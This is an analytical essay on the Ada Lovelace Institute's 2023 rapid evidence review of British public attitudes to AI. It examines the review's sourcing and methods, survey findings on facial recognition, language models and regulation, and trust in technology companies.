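# "What do the public think about AI?": the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 evidence review

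## What is the review and how was it made?

*What do the public think about AI?*, by Octavia Field Reid, Anna Colom and Roshni Modhvadia, is a rapid evidence review, a quick synthesis of existing studies that does not claim to search as completely as a systematic review. It covers about thirty studies, most of them British, of how people view artificial intelligence (AI). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, published it on 26 October 2023. The authors report that people's views depend on what AI is used for, that people worry most when it replaces human judgement in decisions about their lives, and that they want independent regulation and a say.

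The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for social research, set up the institute in 2018 and funds it. In the podcast *The Public and AI*, Colom described it as an independent body whose mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. Its staff run surveys and citizens' juries and argue for policies. Earlier in 2023 the institute had published two policy papers arguing for public participation in governing AI. Field Reid and colleagues write that it was founded on the principle that decisions about AI lack legitimacy without the views of the people most affected. This background is relevant to the review's finding that people want to be involved.

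The review was timed around the AI Safety Summit, the international meeting on advanced AI that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The authors wrote for policymakers "in the context of" the summit and afterwards. In the trade press, Research Live's *Ada Lovelace Institute publishes AI evidence review* also mentioned the coming summit in its first line. The authors worked quickly. Many of the web pages in their notes have access dates between August and October 2023, and one was accessed on the day of publication.

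The review was also modelled on *Who cares what the public think?* (Peppin, 2022), which reviewed nearly 40 studies of UK attitudes to data for the same institute while the government was rethinking its data policy. Peppin cited a 2020 academic review that found attitudes to data so complex and so dependent on context that no single study was likely to settle what people think. Peppin described the 2022 paper as a "curated overview" and drew it from research that the institute had already used to form its own policy positions. The 2023 review repeats several of the 2022 paper's five findings, applied to AI instead of data, including the support for more and better regulation and the warning that concern is not the same as ignorance.

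### From searches to seven findings

Field Reid and colleagues asked what the existing evidence shows about people's views on AI, and what methods policymakers can use to involve the public in decisions about it.

The researchers started with the institute's own research with the public and added studies found through online keyword searches. They also included recent studies that the searches had missed but that they came across or received through professional networks. They assessed the studies for quality and relevance and kept those whose methods gave them enough confidence. They then used thematic analysis, sorting what the studies reported into recurring themes, and arranged the themes as seven findings aimed at policy professionals. Findings 1 to 5 cover the public's views on AI, and Findings 6 and 7 cover gaps in the research and ways of involving people. Three people commented on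 a draft, including a member of the institute's advisory board.

The authors say their oldest evidence dates from 2014 and the vast majority from 2018 or later. The only 2014 entry in the bibliography is a book about citizens' forums, and the earliest dated study of attitudes is from 2018. The authors preferred recent work because events such as the COVID-19 pandemic and the spread of ChatGPT had changed how people see technology.

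The review uses some ordinary words in a special sense. "The public" means citizens and residents, as opposed to companies, policy professionals and civil society organisations, and it takes a plural verb as a reminder that society contains many publics with unequal power. The authors note that "safety" has no agreed definition and want it to be as broad for AI as it is for medicines or air travel, though the studies they cite did not necessarily ask about safety. When they write that the public "expect" something, they mean that people require it, not that people predict it.

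The review also uses the term "AI" broadly. Because AI systems rely on data, the authors include research on attitudes to data where they consider it relevant, so some of the evidence is about vaccine passports or the sharing of health records.

### What thirty studies can show

The review includes different kinds of study, which answer different questions. Its categories add up to 30 studies, although *Young voices shaping tomorrow*, a Teach Computing article for computing teachers, gives the total as 29.

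| Kind of study | Number | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative survey: a questionnaire for a sample that matches the population | 14 | How widely people hold a view, how groups differ, how views change | Closed questions reveal little about reasons, and people answer without time to learn or discuss |
| Deliberative research: a varied group hears evidence, discusses it over hours or days and reaches conclusions | 9 | What people recommend once they know more | Groups are small, and their informed conclusions may differ from what most people think now |
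| Interviews and focus groups | 6 | The range of views, the reasons behind them, the trade-offs people make | No measure of how common each view is |
| Peer research: people who share the experience under study help to design or carry out the work | 1 | Problems that outside researchers might not think to ask about | One study of one setting |

Field Reid and colleagues name surveys, deliberation and co-designed research as their three main types of evidence. This is odd, since only one study (on inequality in digital health services) used co-designed research, while six used interviews and focus groups. They also suggest that more in-depth engagement may be needed, because there are few deliberative studies compared with surveys.

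Surveys make up almost half of the total, and their quality varies more than the label "representative" suggests. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), drew on a database of public opinion surveys about AI. Of 112 studies, 43% recruited people online with no quotas or other adjustment to match the population, 39% made some adjustment, and 18% used probability samples, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Surveys with good samples can still produce misleading headlines. Dreksler and colleagues cite an Office for National Statistics survey in which 28% of British adults saw more risk than benefit in AI and 14% saw more benefit than risk. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but the largest group, 43%, thought risks and benefits were equal.

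Field Reid and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not attempt a comprehensive or systematic search. Their evidence comes largely from the UK, and most of the rest from other English-speaking countries, which they call a limitation for a global conversation about AI. Minority groups are underrepresented. Even the institute's own national survey reached too few Black and Asian people to represent their views well, although some of the technologies discussed may affect them most. Evidence on foundation models, the large adaptable models behind tools such as ChatGPT, was scarce in 2023, and the passage about them relies on one qualitative study.

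### How much of the evidence is the institute's own

The published text does not give the search terms, the databases, the number of studies the authors rejected or the criteria they used to judge quality. It also does not list the thirty studies. The bibliography mixes them with policy papers and handbooks on deliberation, without marking which are which. Rapid reviews give up completeness for speed, which is reasonable a week before a summit, but a list of included studies would have taken little extra work. Without one, nobody outside the institute can repeat the selection or check whether it left out studies with contrary findings.

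The notes give a rough idea of which sources the review relies on most. Of the 185 notes in the web version, 23 cite the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a nationally representative survey of over 4,000 British adults (the Ada–Turing survey). Another 51 cite other work from the Ada Lovelace Institute, including 40 that cite its research on public attitudes. Together, these 74 notes make up two in five of the total. The most cited work after the Ada–Turing survey, with 15 notes, is the institute's report on citizens' juries about the use of data in pandemics, which is only partly about AI. The Ada–Turing survey, the review's main source, dates from November 2022. It therefore mostly or wholly predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on the last day of that month, one of the events that the authors gave as a reason for preferring recent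 research.

Counting notes is a crude measure, because a survey that asks about 17 uses of AI will come up often in any review of this kind. It is also fine for an institute to use its own research. But Field Reid and colleagues repeatedly call the evidence "consistent", and agreement between studies is less persuasive when the studies are not separate, as is sometimes the case here.

The 2023 review cites four sources for its statement that the public demand regulation of data and AI: Peppin's 2022 review, the institute's pandemic juries, its Citizens' Biometrics Council (a deliberation on technologies such as facial recognition) and a survey by the think tank Doteveryone. These sources are not independent, because Peppin had already drawn on the Council, Doteveryone's surveys and the institute's juries about data in health emergencies. But the claim has more support than this overlap suggests,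 since Peppin also uses evidence from outside the institute, including surveys by the data protection regulator.

Finding 5, that people want a meaningful say in decisions about AI, has a different weakness. Its twelve notes trace back to five pieces of research, none of them a survey: the Biometrics Council, the pandemic juries, the institute's peer research on digital health, a public dialogue for the NHS AI Lab and a project with children in Scotland. In each, the people who supported participation had already agreed to take part in a participatory or deliberative project. People who give several days to a citizens' jury probably value participation more than those who decline the invitation.

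Other claims have stronger support. As evidence that people distrust private companies as developers or regulators of AI, the review cites the Ada–Turing survey, a UK government tracker, an American academic survey and the NHS dialogue. Separate teams carried out this work in two countries using different methods, so their agreement is much more convincing.

### Do researchers find what they already believe?

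Susan Oman and Sara Cannizzaro, of the University of Sheffield, led an evidence review for Public Voices in AI, a research project of 2024–25. They looked at who does the research as well as what people told the researchers, recording each item's motives, funding and methods alongside the participants' views and backgrounds. Oman's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* puts the number of items at 320. The slides of an earlier talk, Oman and Cannizzaro's *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, put it at around 350.

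Oman reports that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is positive too, while critics tend to find that the public is worried. This pattern held for AI in general, for specific technologies such as facial recognition and for fields such as health. Oman's explanation is that researchers' motives and methods shape their results, for instance through whom they ask and how they word the questions. One study reported that Black women support AI in breast cancer diagnosis. Oman writes that its researchers had approached only Black women and had worded the questions so that they could easily make this claim. Oman gives no figure for the overall pattern, so its strength is hard to judge. The public's views could also influence the researchers', since researchers who keep meeting worried people may become critics.

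An institute that campaigns for regulation and participation, and reports that the public want both, fits the pattern. That does not make the report wrong, but it is a reason to check whether people with other commitments find the same results. One of Oman and Cannizzaro's slides has a different emphasis. It quotes a survey of 15,000 people in which most respondents "were not concerned with AI at all" and few brought up ethical issues. The description fits work in Germany by Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović. Field Reid and colleagues cite that work twice, for mixed views and for fears about jobs, but do not mention the indifference.

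Oman and Cannizzaro have ties to the institute. It was a partner in Public Voices in AI, and the project team included two of the review's three authors, Field Reid and Modhvadia, and two of the three people who had commented on the review's draft. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), Oman and Field Reid were to launch in July 2026 a case book of more than 80 participatory projects on AI.

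### Two later reviews

The GovAI review, by Dreksler and colleagues, has almost the same title as the institute's and a similar approach to searching for literature. Dreksler and colleagues call their work non-systematic, concentrate on surveys from North America and Europe, and offer their conclusions as best guesses. They used their database of 218 studies to produce figures on how researchers run surveys, but not to select the literature they summarise. They cite the Ada–Turing survey but do not include the institute's review in their list of earlier reviews.

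Unlike the other two, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) documents its search. The researchers searched Google Scholar and Crossref in January 2025 and published their four search strings. They found over 1,000 items and scored each for relevance out of five, giving one point, for example, if "AI" was in the title. They cut these to about 150, followed up the references and ended with 251 items, each with a quality score from 1 to 5. The reference list is untidy and includes some papers twice, but readers can see these faults because the list is published. Funding came through a security research partnership funded by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, whose interests are very different from those of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

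Systematic searches can miss evidence too. Oman (2025) argues in *Assuring Inclusive AI* that the usual quality standards exclude small participatory studies and, with them, people whom research already neglects. The review by Biały and colleagues partly supports this. Nearly 60% of its items are surveys, its breakdown of methods has no category for citizens' juries, and its reference list has no entry for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute's looser method found evidence that this review missed. Because the review does not cite the Ada–Turing survey, it is also a useful check on the institute's findings, since any agreement cannot come from both teams relying on that survey.

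The three reviews agree on the main points, including that attitudes to AI depend heavily on what it is used for. Biały and colleagues find more support where AI assists human work, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where it replaces judgement or threatens rights. The institute reported much the same two years earlier. Dreksler and colleagues find general support for regulation and low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. They add that trust in governments is often not high.

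The reviews differ in emphasis and in which groups they describe as worried. In the institute's review, Field Reid and colleagues stress that educated and well-informed people are more concerned about some technologies. Biały and colleagues find that younger people, men and the better educated are generally more positive, though computer literacy can also increase worries about privacy. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can be more worried about certain risks. Bias and discrimination are prominent in the institute's review, whereas a large international survey cited by Biały and colleagues ranks them below cybersecurity and loss of privacy. The public's wish for a say in decisions is a separate finding in the institute's review but is not among the six headline results of Dreksler and colleagues.

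## Which uses of AI do people welcome, and which worry them?

The review's central finding is that people judge each use of AI separately rather than seeing AI as a single thing. They often see both benefits and dangers in the same use. Most of the supporting figures come from the first Ada–Turing survey.

### Seventeen uses instead of one

Earlier surveys had mostly asked about AI in general or about a few uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute thought answers about "AI" were hard to interpret because the term is so broad and few people can define it. In a 2022 government survey, only 13% said they could give a full explanation. The researchers therefore asked about 17 specific uses, from robotic vacuum cleaners to autonomous weapons, that were becoming policy priorities or spreading in public life. They described each use, then asked separately how beneficial and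 how concerning it would be, so a respondent could answer "very" to both.

The 4,010 participants came from a standing panel of about 24,700 adults in Great Britain, whom the polling company Kantar had recruited by random sampling. Of these participants, 252 answered by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. To keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes, the researchers asked each person about only nine of the 17 uses. Everyone answered questions about unlocking a phone with one's face, but only about half the sample answered questions about each of the other uses. The survey ran during November and December 2022, so some people answered after ChatGPT's release, though before most of the publicity about it.

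The review's figures match the survey report. Most people saw 11 of the 17 uses as beneficial, and 88% said this of AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan, which the review rounds to "nine out of ten". Given a list of possible worries about AI in recruitment, 64% chose employers relying on it too heavily instead of on professional judgement.

The review reports that 55% of respondents were concerned about virtual healthcare assistants and 48% about robotic care assistants, but it leaves out that more than half also thought each of these beneficial. The researchers scored benefit and concern from 0 to 3, then subtracted concern from benefit to get a "net benefit" for each use. Net benefit was slightly positive for robotic care assistants and about zero for virtual healthcare assistants. Concern outweighed benefit for only five uses: autonomous weapons, driverless cars, the screening of job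 applications, and targeted advertising on social media for products and for political parties.

### What makes a use welcome

Field Reid and colleagues find that people are most comfortable with AI doing mechanical tasks, such as sorting data or speeding up a diagnosis, and least comfortable with its use in decisions that call for moral judgement. Participants in workshops in Finland, Germany, the UK and the USA gave examples of such decisions, including allowing for a catastrophe in someone's life or giving a person a chance. A Finnish participant did not believe an AI could know whether they were suitable for a job.

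High stakes alone do not put people off AI, since they welcome its use in cancer diagnosis. The survey's descriptions suggest that the role left to humans might also matter. Respondents read that AI gives a doctor a prediction about cancer and gives a bank a prediction about a loan, and both uses scored positively. They read that many employers who use AI screening look only at the applications the computer has marked as a match, and job screening scored negatively. They also read that many benefit claims go no further unless the computer marks them as eligible, and views on that use were evenly balanced. This pattern fits the review's claim that people object to AI replacing human judgement. It also means that respondents were reacting partly to the role the wording gave to humans, particularly for unfamiliar uses such as assessing benefit claims, which only 19% had heard of.

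Even for cancer scans, the most popular use, 56% of those asked had the same concern, that professionals would rely too heavily on the technology.

Some objections are specific to one kind of use. The most common concern about robotic care assistants, chosen by 78%, was the loss of human contact. Privacy matters most with everyday products. 68% worried that targeted advertising for products would gather personal information and share it with third parties, and 57% had the same worry about smart speakers. Job losses worried 46% when they considered robotic carers and 47% when they considered facial recognition at the border, where it would replace staff.

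The survey gives less support to the review's emphasis on bias. In the survey, 41% thought AI would be less likely than recruiters to discriminate, and 39% thought it would be less likely than bank staff to do so. According to the survey report, very few people chose discrimination as a concern about facial recognition by police or at the border. The review does not mention these results. Its evidence that people worry about bias comes mainly from deliberative research, in which participants had time to hear about the problem and organisers made a point of including people affected by it.

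### Facial recognition, from the phone to the street

Facial recognition works in much the same way in all its uses. Software turns a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored ones. A phone checks whether the person using it is its owner, an airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph, and police systems compare faces on camera with a database that may include suspects, missing persons and possible witnesses.

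Field Reid and colleagues quote a member of the Citizens' Biometrics Council to show how much context matters. This person said that using biometrics to get money out of the bank was "pretty uncontroversial", but that police using it to identify people in the street raised other issues.

*The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) describes a council of 50 people whom the Ada Lovelace Institute recruited from around Bristol and Manchester and paid for their time. The Institute aimed for a mix of ages, ethnic backgrounds, disabilities, occupations and attitudes to data. Members took part in 60 hours of workshops between February and October 2020, first in person and then online because of the pandemic. They questioned police strategists, technology developers, regulators and campaigners. Three smaller groups, for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, suggested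 topics beforehand and commented on the results.

The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, so it was not a neutral host of the discussions. But it appointed an outside firm to run them and another to evaluate them.

Council members had few objections to using biometrics to unlock phones. They disagreed about a gym that had replaced its membership cards with face scans. One liked not having a card to forget, while another thought the gym was getting very personal information in return for very little. They were also divided over police use. In its recommendation, one group accepted cameras watching crowds outside a railway station but rejected cameras worn by officers, because these disproportionately affect Black people and other ethnic minorities. A member who had been to Extinction Rebellion protests wondered who might end up on a police watchlist.

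Council members wrote their recommendations in small groups, and Peppin warns against reading them as a consensus. Some are incompatible. For example, one recommendation is for 99% accuracy in police systems and at least 95% elsewhere, while another is for 100%. Phrases in the review such as "the Council felt" hide these disagreements.

In the 2022 survey, by contrast, 86% of respondents thought facial recognition for policing was beneficial. It ranked above unlocking a phone and was one of the three most popular uses, along with cancer scans and border control. Field Reid and colleagues report people's worries about false accusations (54% chose this concern) but not the 86% figure. The Council member's remark is good evidence that people distinguish between uses, but not of how most people rank them.

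Wording probably explains part of the gap. The survey's description mentioned missing persons and victims of crime, while Council members had spent hours on watchlists and error rates. A survey by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also found that purpose matters. In it, 63% were comfortable with police using facial recognition, rising to 78% for finding missing people and 77% for identifying suspects after an incident.

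### Forty people on foundation models

The only study of foundation models in the review is Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public perceptions of foundation models* (2023), commissioned by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It consisted of six two-hour online focus groups, with around 40 participants in total, held within a week in May and June 2023. Four groups were members of the general public, divided by age and social grade. One was early adopters who felt able to explain how the models work, and one was public sector workers.

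The researchers presented seven possible uses, all in the public sector. Participants were most comfortable with medical research and with planning for towns and cities, where they thought a mistake would do little direct harm to any individual. They were least comfortable with AI advising call centre staff who deal with benefit claimants, because a wrong answer could cost someone money and because callers in trouble need sympathy. They liked the idea of a model summarising a patient's history for a doctor, but thought it should not suggest a treatment.

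These results come from focus groups, so they show how people reason but not how common each view is. None of the seven uses was commercial or personal, though some participants mentioned using ChatGPT for fun, for coding at work or for university study.

The review also changes the emphasis in places. It says bias was "front of mind" for participants, but Thinks Insight & Strategy reports that bias was often less front of mind than inaccuracy and that people were less likely to raise it unprompted. The review discusses job losses before the loss of skills, although participants worried more about people losing skills. Both block quotations on this subject come from the early adopters, whom the review calls only "interviewees". It also leaves out a finding relevant to the AI Safety Summit: participants had heard warnings about human extinction but did not raise the subject themselves or share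 the concern.

### Two years later

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute repeated their survey with 3,513 people between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They kept six of the original 17 uses and added mental health chatbots and large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT. This time everyone answered questions about all eight uses.

| Use of AI, late 2024 | See it as beneficial | Concerned about it |
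|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Two years after ChatGPT's release, people still viewed some uses of AI more favourably than others. Using AI for cancer scans remained popular, with 86% seeing a benefit, and loan assessment kept a positive net score. People had a fairly good opinion of LLMs in general but a poor one of chatbots that offer emotional support, which 68% feared would lead to a loss of human contact.

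The survey also gave some support to the focus groups' findings. The most common worry about LLMs, which 66% chose, was that they would weaken people's problem-solving and critical thinking. Of those surveyed, 61% had already heard of LLMs and 40% had used one for at least one task on the researchers' list.

Concern rose for all six uses covered in both surveys, while the share of people who saw benefits hardly changed. The largest reported rise was for assessing benefit claims, from 44% to 59%. Concern about robotic care assistants rose from 48% to 58%, which made their net score slightly negative. The share of people who feared that police facial recognition would gather personal information and share it with third parties also rose, from 38% in 2022 to 56% in 2024.

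The researchers call these comparisons indicative rather than conclusive, with good reason. They used a different panel, run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), and included Northern Ireland for the first time. They also defined AI differently, and because they questioned different people, the results can't show whether any individual became more worried. Some of the rise in concern is still likely to be real, because a more pessimistic panel would probably have seen fewer benefits as well, and this one did not.

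### Do people who know more worry more?

Field Reid and colleagues claim that educated and well-informed people are more concerned about some technologies. If they are right, this is evidence against the assumption that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it and will accept it once someone explains it.

The claim combines education, feeling informed and having heard of a particular use, which are different things. In the first survey, graduates and people who felt well informed about technology were less likely to think that the benefits of facial recognition outweighed the concerns. But for seven uses, including cancer scans, robotic care assistants and even autonomous weapons, people who had heard of the use had a better opinion of it. People who had heard of targeted advertising were more worried about it. The review reports the findings of greater worry but omits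 the seven findings of a better opinion.

The review's other evidence is weaker than it looks. For "similar findings" it names a government attitudes tracker, but the note cites a different survey from 2019. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that, among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose 16 points in eight months. That rise does not show that this group was more worried than everyone else.

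In the 2024 results, graduates were again less positive about most uses, except driverless cars and robotic care assistants. People who had heard of a use were more positive about it in every case except police facial recognition and LLMs. So the link between education and concern lasted, but the review's statement about awareness is wrong for most of the uses in the survey. These results don't show causation, since people who enjoy new technology may hear about more of it, and people who feel informed may not be. The results are evidence against the idea that doubts about AI come mainly from people with little education.

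### Ethnicity, income and politics

The first survey included only 90 Black respondents. For the second, the researchers recruited more people from groups that surveys tend to miss. They had hoped for 380 Black respondents, but the panel had only 353 Black members. They invited all 353, and 198 took part. The second survey also included 433 Asian respondents.

Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. With 198 people, the margin of error is about seven points either way, or somewhat more after weighting, so the gap is too large to be sampling error. The report's figures on fear of false accusations are inconsistent. Its summary gives 66% for Black and 62% for Asian respondents, while its main text gives 62% and 61%. In both versions, both groups were more worried than the public overall, at 54%.

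In both groups, 80% saw LLMs as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public, so these respondents were not more negative about AI in general. Income had a more consistent effect. People on low incomes had lower net scores for most uses, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and other differences.

The review does not discuss politics. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes report, compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. It uses data from the second wave of the Ada–Turing survey, so it examines that survey more closely but does not independently confirm it.

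People on the right had higher net scores for every use except driverless cars, where the two sides scored the same. The difference arose mostly because people on the left were more concerned. About 35% on each side saw mental health chatbots as beneficial, but 68% on the left were concerned about them, against 59% on the right. Libertarians were more favourable than authoritarians to driverless cars and robotic carers and less favourable to AI in policing and welfare. Most of these links remained after Sippy and colleagues allowed for ethnicity, income, age, education and digital skills, though they were fairly weak.

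People's politics made the most difference to their views where the state uses AI on citizens. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores mean the benefits outweigh the concerns, assessing welfare claims scored −0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Police facial recognition had the widest gap of any use, scoring 0.7 among libertarians and 1.6 among authoritarians, though both groups were positive on balance.

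## How do people want AI governed, and whom do they trust?

In the review's fourth finding, Field Reid and colleagues report that people want independent regulation with "teeth", trust researchers more than companies, and expect explanations and appeals when AI makes decisions about them. There is fairly strong evidence that people want regulation and distrust companies, but much weaker evidence that they would accept less accurate decisions in return for an explanation. Two of the studies the review cites for that last claim largely support the opposite.

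### A regulator with "teeth"

The idea that regulation needs "teeth", meaning the power to punish, comes from the Citizens' Biometrics Council. Its members thought too many bodies shared responsibility for oversight. They wanted one independent body to bring that oversight together and impose penalties that matched the seriousness of each breach. They also wanted checks before a system was used, including an accuracy test and a review by an ethics committee.

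Members of the institute's juries on data in pandemics asked for an independent regulator that included ordinary citizens and could hold data-driven technology to account. Participants in the NHS AI Lab's public dialogue on health data asked only for "some level of independent oversight" of decisions.

These groups discussed biometrics, pandemic data and health records, so their views alone can't show that people want a regulator for AI as a whole. Surveys give more direct evidence. In the first Ada–Turing survey, respondents could choose up to two of seven bodies as most responsible for making sure that AI is safe. Although most respondents didn't choose an independent regulator, it was still the most common answer, at 41%, compared with 26% for the next.

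The second survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, asked about four specific powers, chosen because they were under discussion for a possible UK AI bill. Of those surveyed, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm. The other three powers were monitoring risks, setting safety standards and obtaining safety information from developers. The questions mentioned no drawbacks to any of the four, which makes them easy to support.

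### Comfort with AI and demand for a law

The review's best-known figures on regulation come from an Ada–Turing survey question about what would make people more comfortable with AI. People could choose any number of seven options, or none. Sixty-two percent chose laws and regulations that ban certain uses and guide all the others, 59% clear procedures for appealing to a human, 56% keeping personal information secure, and 54% clear explanations of how AI works. The least popular option got 38%.

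People who said a law would reassure them did not necessarily want Parliament to pass one. Some might think existing laws, such as data protection law, are enough. Others might expect a new law to cost more than it was worth, and the question did not mention costs. The question also combined bans with general guidance, so people who wanted only one of these could not say so. The answers could also understate support for laws, because someone who wants strict laws but would still feel uneasy with them in place has no reason to choose that option.

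Field Reid and colleagues describe the question accurately. The survey report's summary goes further and cites the 62% as evidence that most people in Britain support regulation of AI. This is probably true, but a poll mentioned later in the report is better evidence. In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked 2,000 UK adults directly about a new government agency for AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines, and by coincidence 62% supported that too.

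By late 2024, the share who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable had risen to 72%, and the share choosing appeals had risen to 65%. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, keeps to the question's wording in its headline, while the survey report calls the change a "rise in demand for laws and regulation". The size of the rise is uncertain because the panel changed between the two surveys, which also affects the other comparisons between them.

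In late 2025 the institute polled 1,928 UK adults solely about regulation. Parker (2025), an associate director at the institute, used the results to argue for binding rules in an opinion piece, *Great (public) expectations*. In the poll, 89% said independent regulation of AI was important, while 1% said it was not at all important, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Only 38% agreed that it mattered to keep pace with other countries on AI even if that meant lighter rules.

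Agree-or-disagree questions tend to exaggerate agreement, because some respondents agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or to save effort. This may have inflated another of the poll's results, that 89% thought AI products should not be released until proven safe, even if this slowed things down. It does not explain why far fewer people agreed with the statement about lighter rules. If anything, true support for lighter rules is below 38%, although some of the other 62% were probably undecided rather than opposed.

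The 89% figure for independent regulation came from a question about importance, which avoids this problem. But few people will call a safeguard unimportant when no drawback is mentioned. The statement about lighter rules is more informative because the rules were paired with a benefit, and most people still did not agree.

### Appeals and consent

The demand for appeals is closely linked to the demand for explanations. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the four-country workshops that the review draws on for its point about moral judgement. There were five three-hour sessions, with 60 people in all. Participants thought an appeal depended on an explanation, because people who don't know why a lender rejected them can't point out that it used the wrong data. Field Reid and colleagues quote a participant in a British study who imagined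 an AI system wrongly flagging them for tax fraud. This person wanted to know the criteria so they could clear their name.

Some workshop participants wanted not only to have mistakes corrected but also to be able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the rules, which Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability". One American described a child falling out of a tree and leaving the family with huge medical bills. A credit score might correctly reflect the missed payments, but a person on the telephone might make allowances for them. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that negotiability can bring back the inconsistency and bias that organisations hope to remove through automation.

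This makes the survey's 59% harder to interpret. "Appealing to a human" could mean asking someone to check for errors or asking for leniency. An appeals procedure that only rechecks the data would satisfy people who want errors checked but disappoint those who want leniency.

The review's evidence on consent comes mainly from small groups. Focus group participants in the UK, the USA and Germany thought people should have the right to consent every time AI was used for something as important as a loan decision. A member of the Biometrics Council complained that organisations treat entering a space as consent to whatever happens there. The institute reconvened the Council in November 2022 to discuss the Information Commissioner's proposed guidance on biometrics. Some members welcomed what the guidance said about consent, while others thought consent would become harder to give as the technology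 spread.

### Whom do people trust?

The first Ada–Turing survey included questions about who should build AI for two public services. For a system that assesses benefit claims, 66% were concerned about private companies developing it, 51% about another government body, 46% about non-profit organisations and 42% about universities. Private companies also caused the most concern for cancer scans, at 61%, compared with 44% for a government body.

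Field Reid and colleagues also cite a 2022 government tracker, in which 43% of respondents trusted big technology companies and 30% trusted social media companies. These figures measure trust in how the companies use data, including whether they would act safely and transparently, rather than trust in their use of AI. The NHS and academic researchers were the most trusted to use data safely.

More recent polls also show distrust of companies. In the 2024 survey, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI. In the institute's 2025 poll, Parker reports, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. In October 2026, Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. The questions differed, so these figures can't show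 whether trust is falling.

Trust in government is also limited. In the 2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Field Reid and colleagues also cite interviews about the government's contact-tracing apps, in which people said they mistrusted ministers partly because they felt the government had ignored citizens and experts. People may want an independent regulator because they want someone to have power over companies but do not fully trust politicians to use it.

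In 2022, 43% of people aged 18 to 24 named the companies developing AI as most responsible for its safety, compared with 17% of people over 55. This seems to contradict the distrust of companies, and the review takes it as a sign that young people have some trust in them. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute suggest instead that young people have seen more harm online and so demand more of developers. This explanation is at least as plausible, since people can hold companies responsible for safety without trusting them to provide it. By 2024, 58% of all respondents named the companies and 58% named an independent regulator. The 2024 report's summary says that 58% wanted "both" to be responsible, but these are two separate results, and the share who chose both may be smaller.

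The review distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on how an institution behaves. A good advertising campaign could increase trust in a company that handles data badly, which would leave people worse off. Field Reid and colleagues repeat an argument from the institute's 2022 review that efforts to "build trust" often put the burden on the public to be more trusting, when institutions should be improving their practices. The pandemic juries similarly said that trust in a technology depended on the conduct of everyone involved, including those who develop, commission and oversee it.

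The finding that 43% of people trust technology companies with data does not show whether those companies deserve that trust. The review predicts that trustworthy systems will win more public acceptance. This is reasonable, but these surveys do not test it, because none compares attitudes before and after an institution improved its conduct.

### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

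Field Reid and colleagues write that it is important for people to understand how AI reaches decisions, even if this makes the decisions less accurate. They cite six studies. One is the first Ada–Turing survey, whose researchers told respondents that AI can be faster and more accurate than humans but that its decisions may be impossible to explain. Respondents then chose one of four statements:

- 10% said accuracy was more important than an explanation.
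- 26% said AI should give an explanation in some circumstances, even at a cost in accuracy.
- 22% said it should always give one, even at that cost.
- 31% said humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

Few people put accuracy first, but only 22% clearly accepted the trade-off in every case. The 26% who chose "some circumstances" might want accuracy to come first in others. The largest group wanted neither kind of AI to make decisions. The results were similar in 2024, when 8% put accuracy first and 37% wanted humans to decide.

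Two other studies cited in the review tested the trade-off more directly. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the USA and the UK. Interpretability here means how easily people can understand why a system reached its decision. In representative samples from both countries, people rated its importance at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant "moderately important". They gave higher ratings when a decision had serious consequences or when the AI was sharing out something scarce, such as vaccines.

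The researchers then made people choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five uses, including hiring and sharing out vaccines. On average they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high.

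The preference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, based on the published statistics. Nussberger and colleagues note that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. The studies of this trade-off had only American participants.

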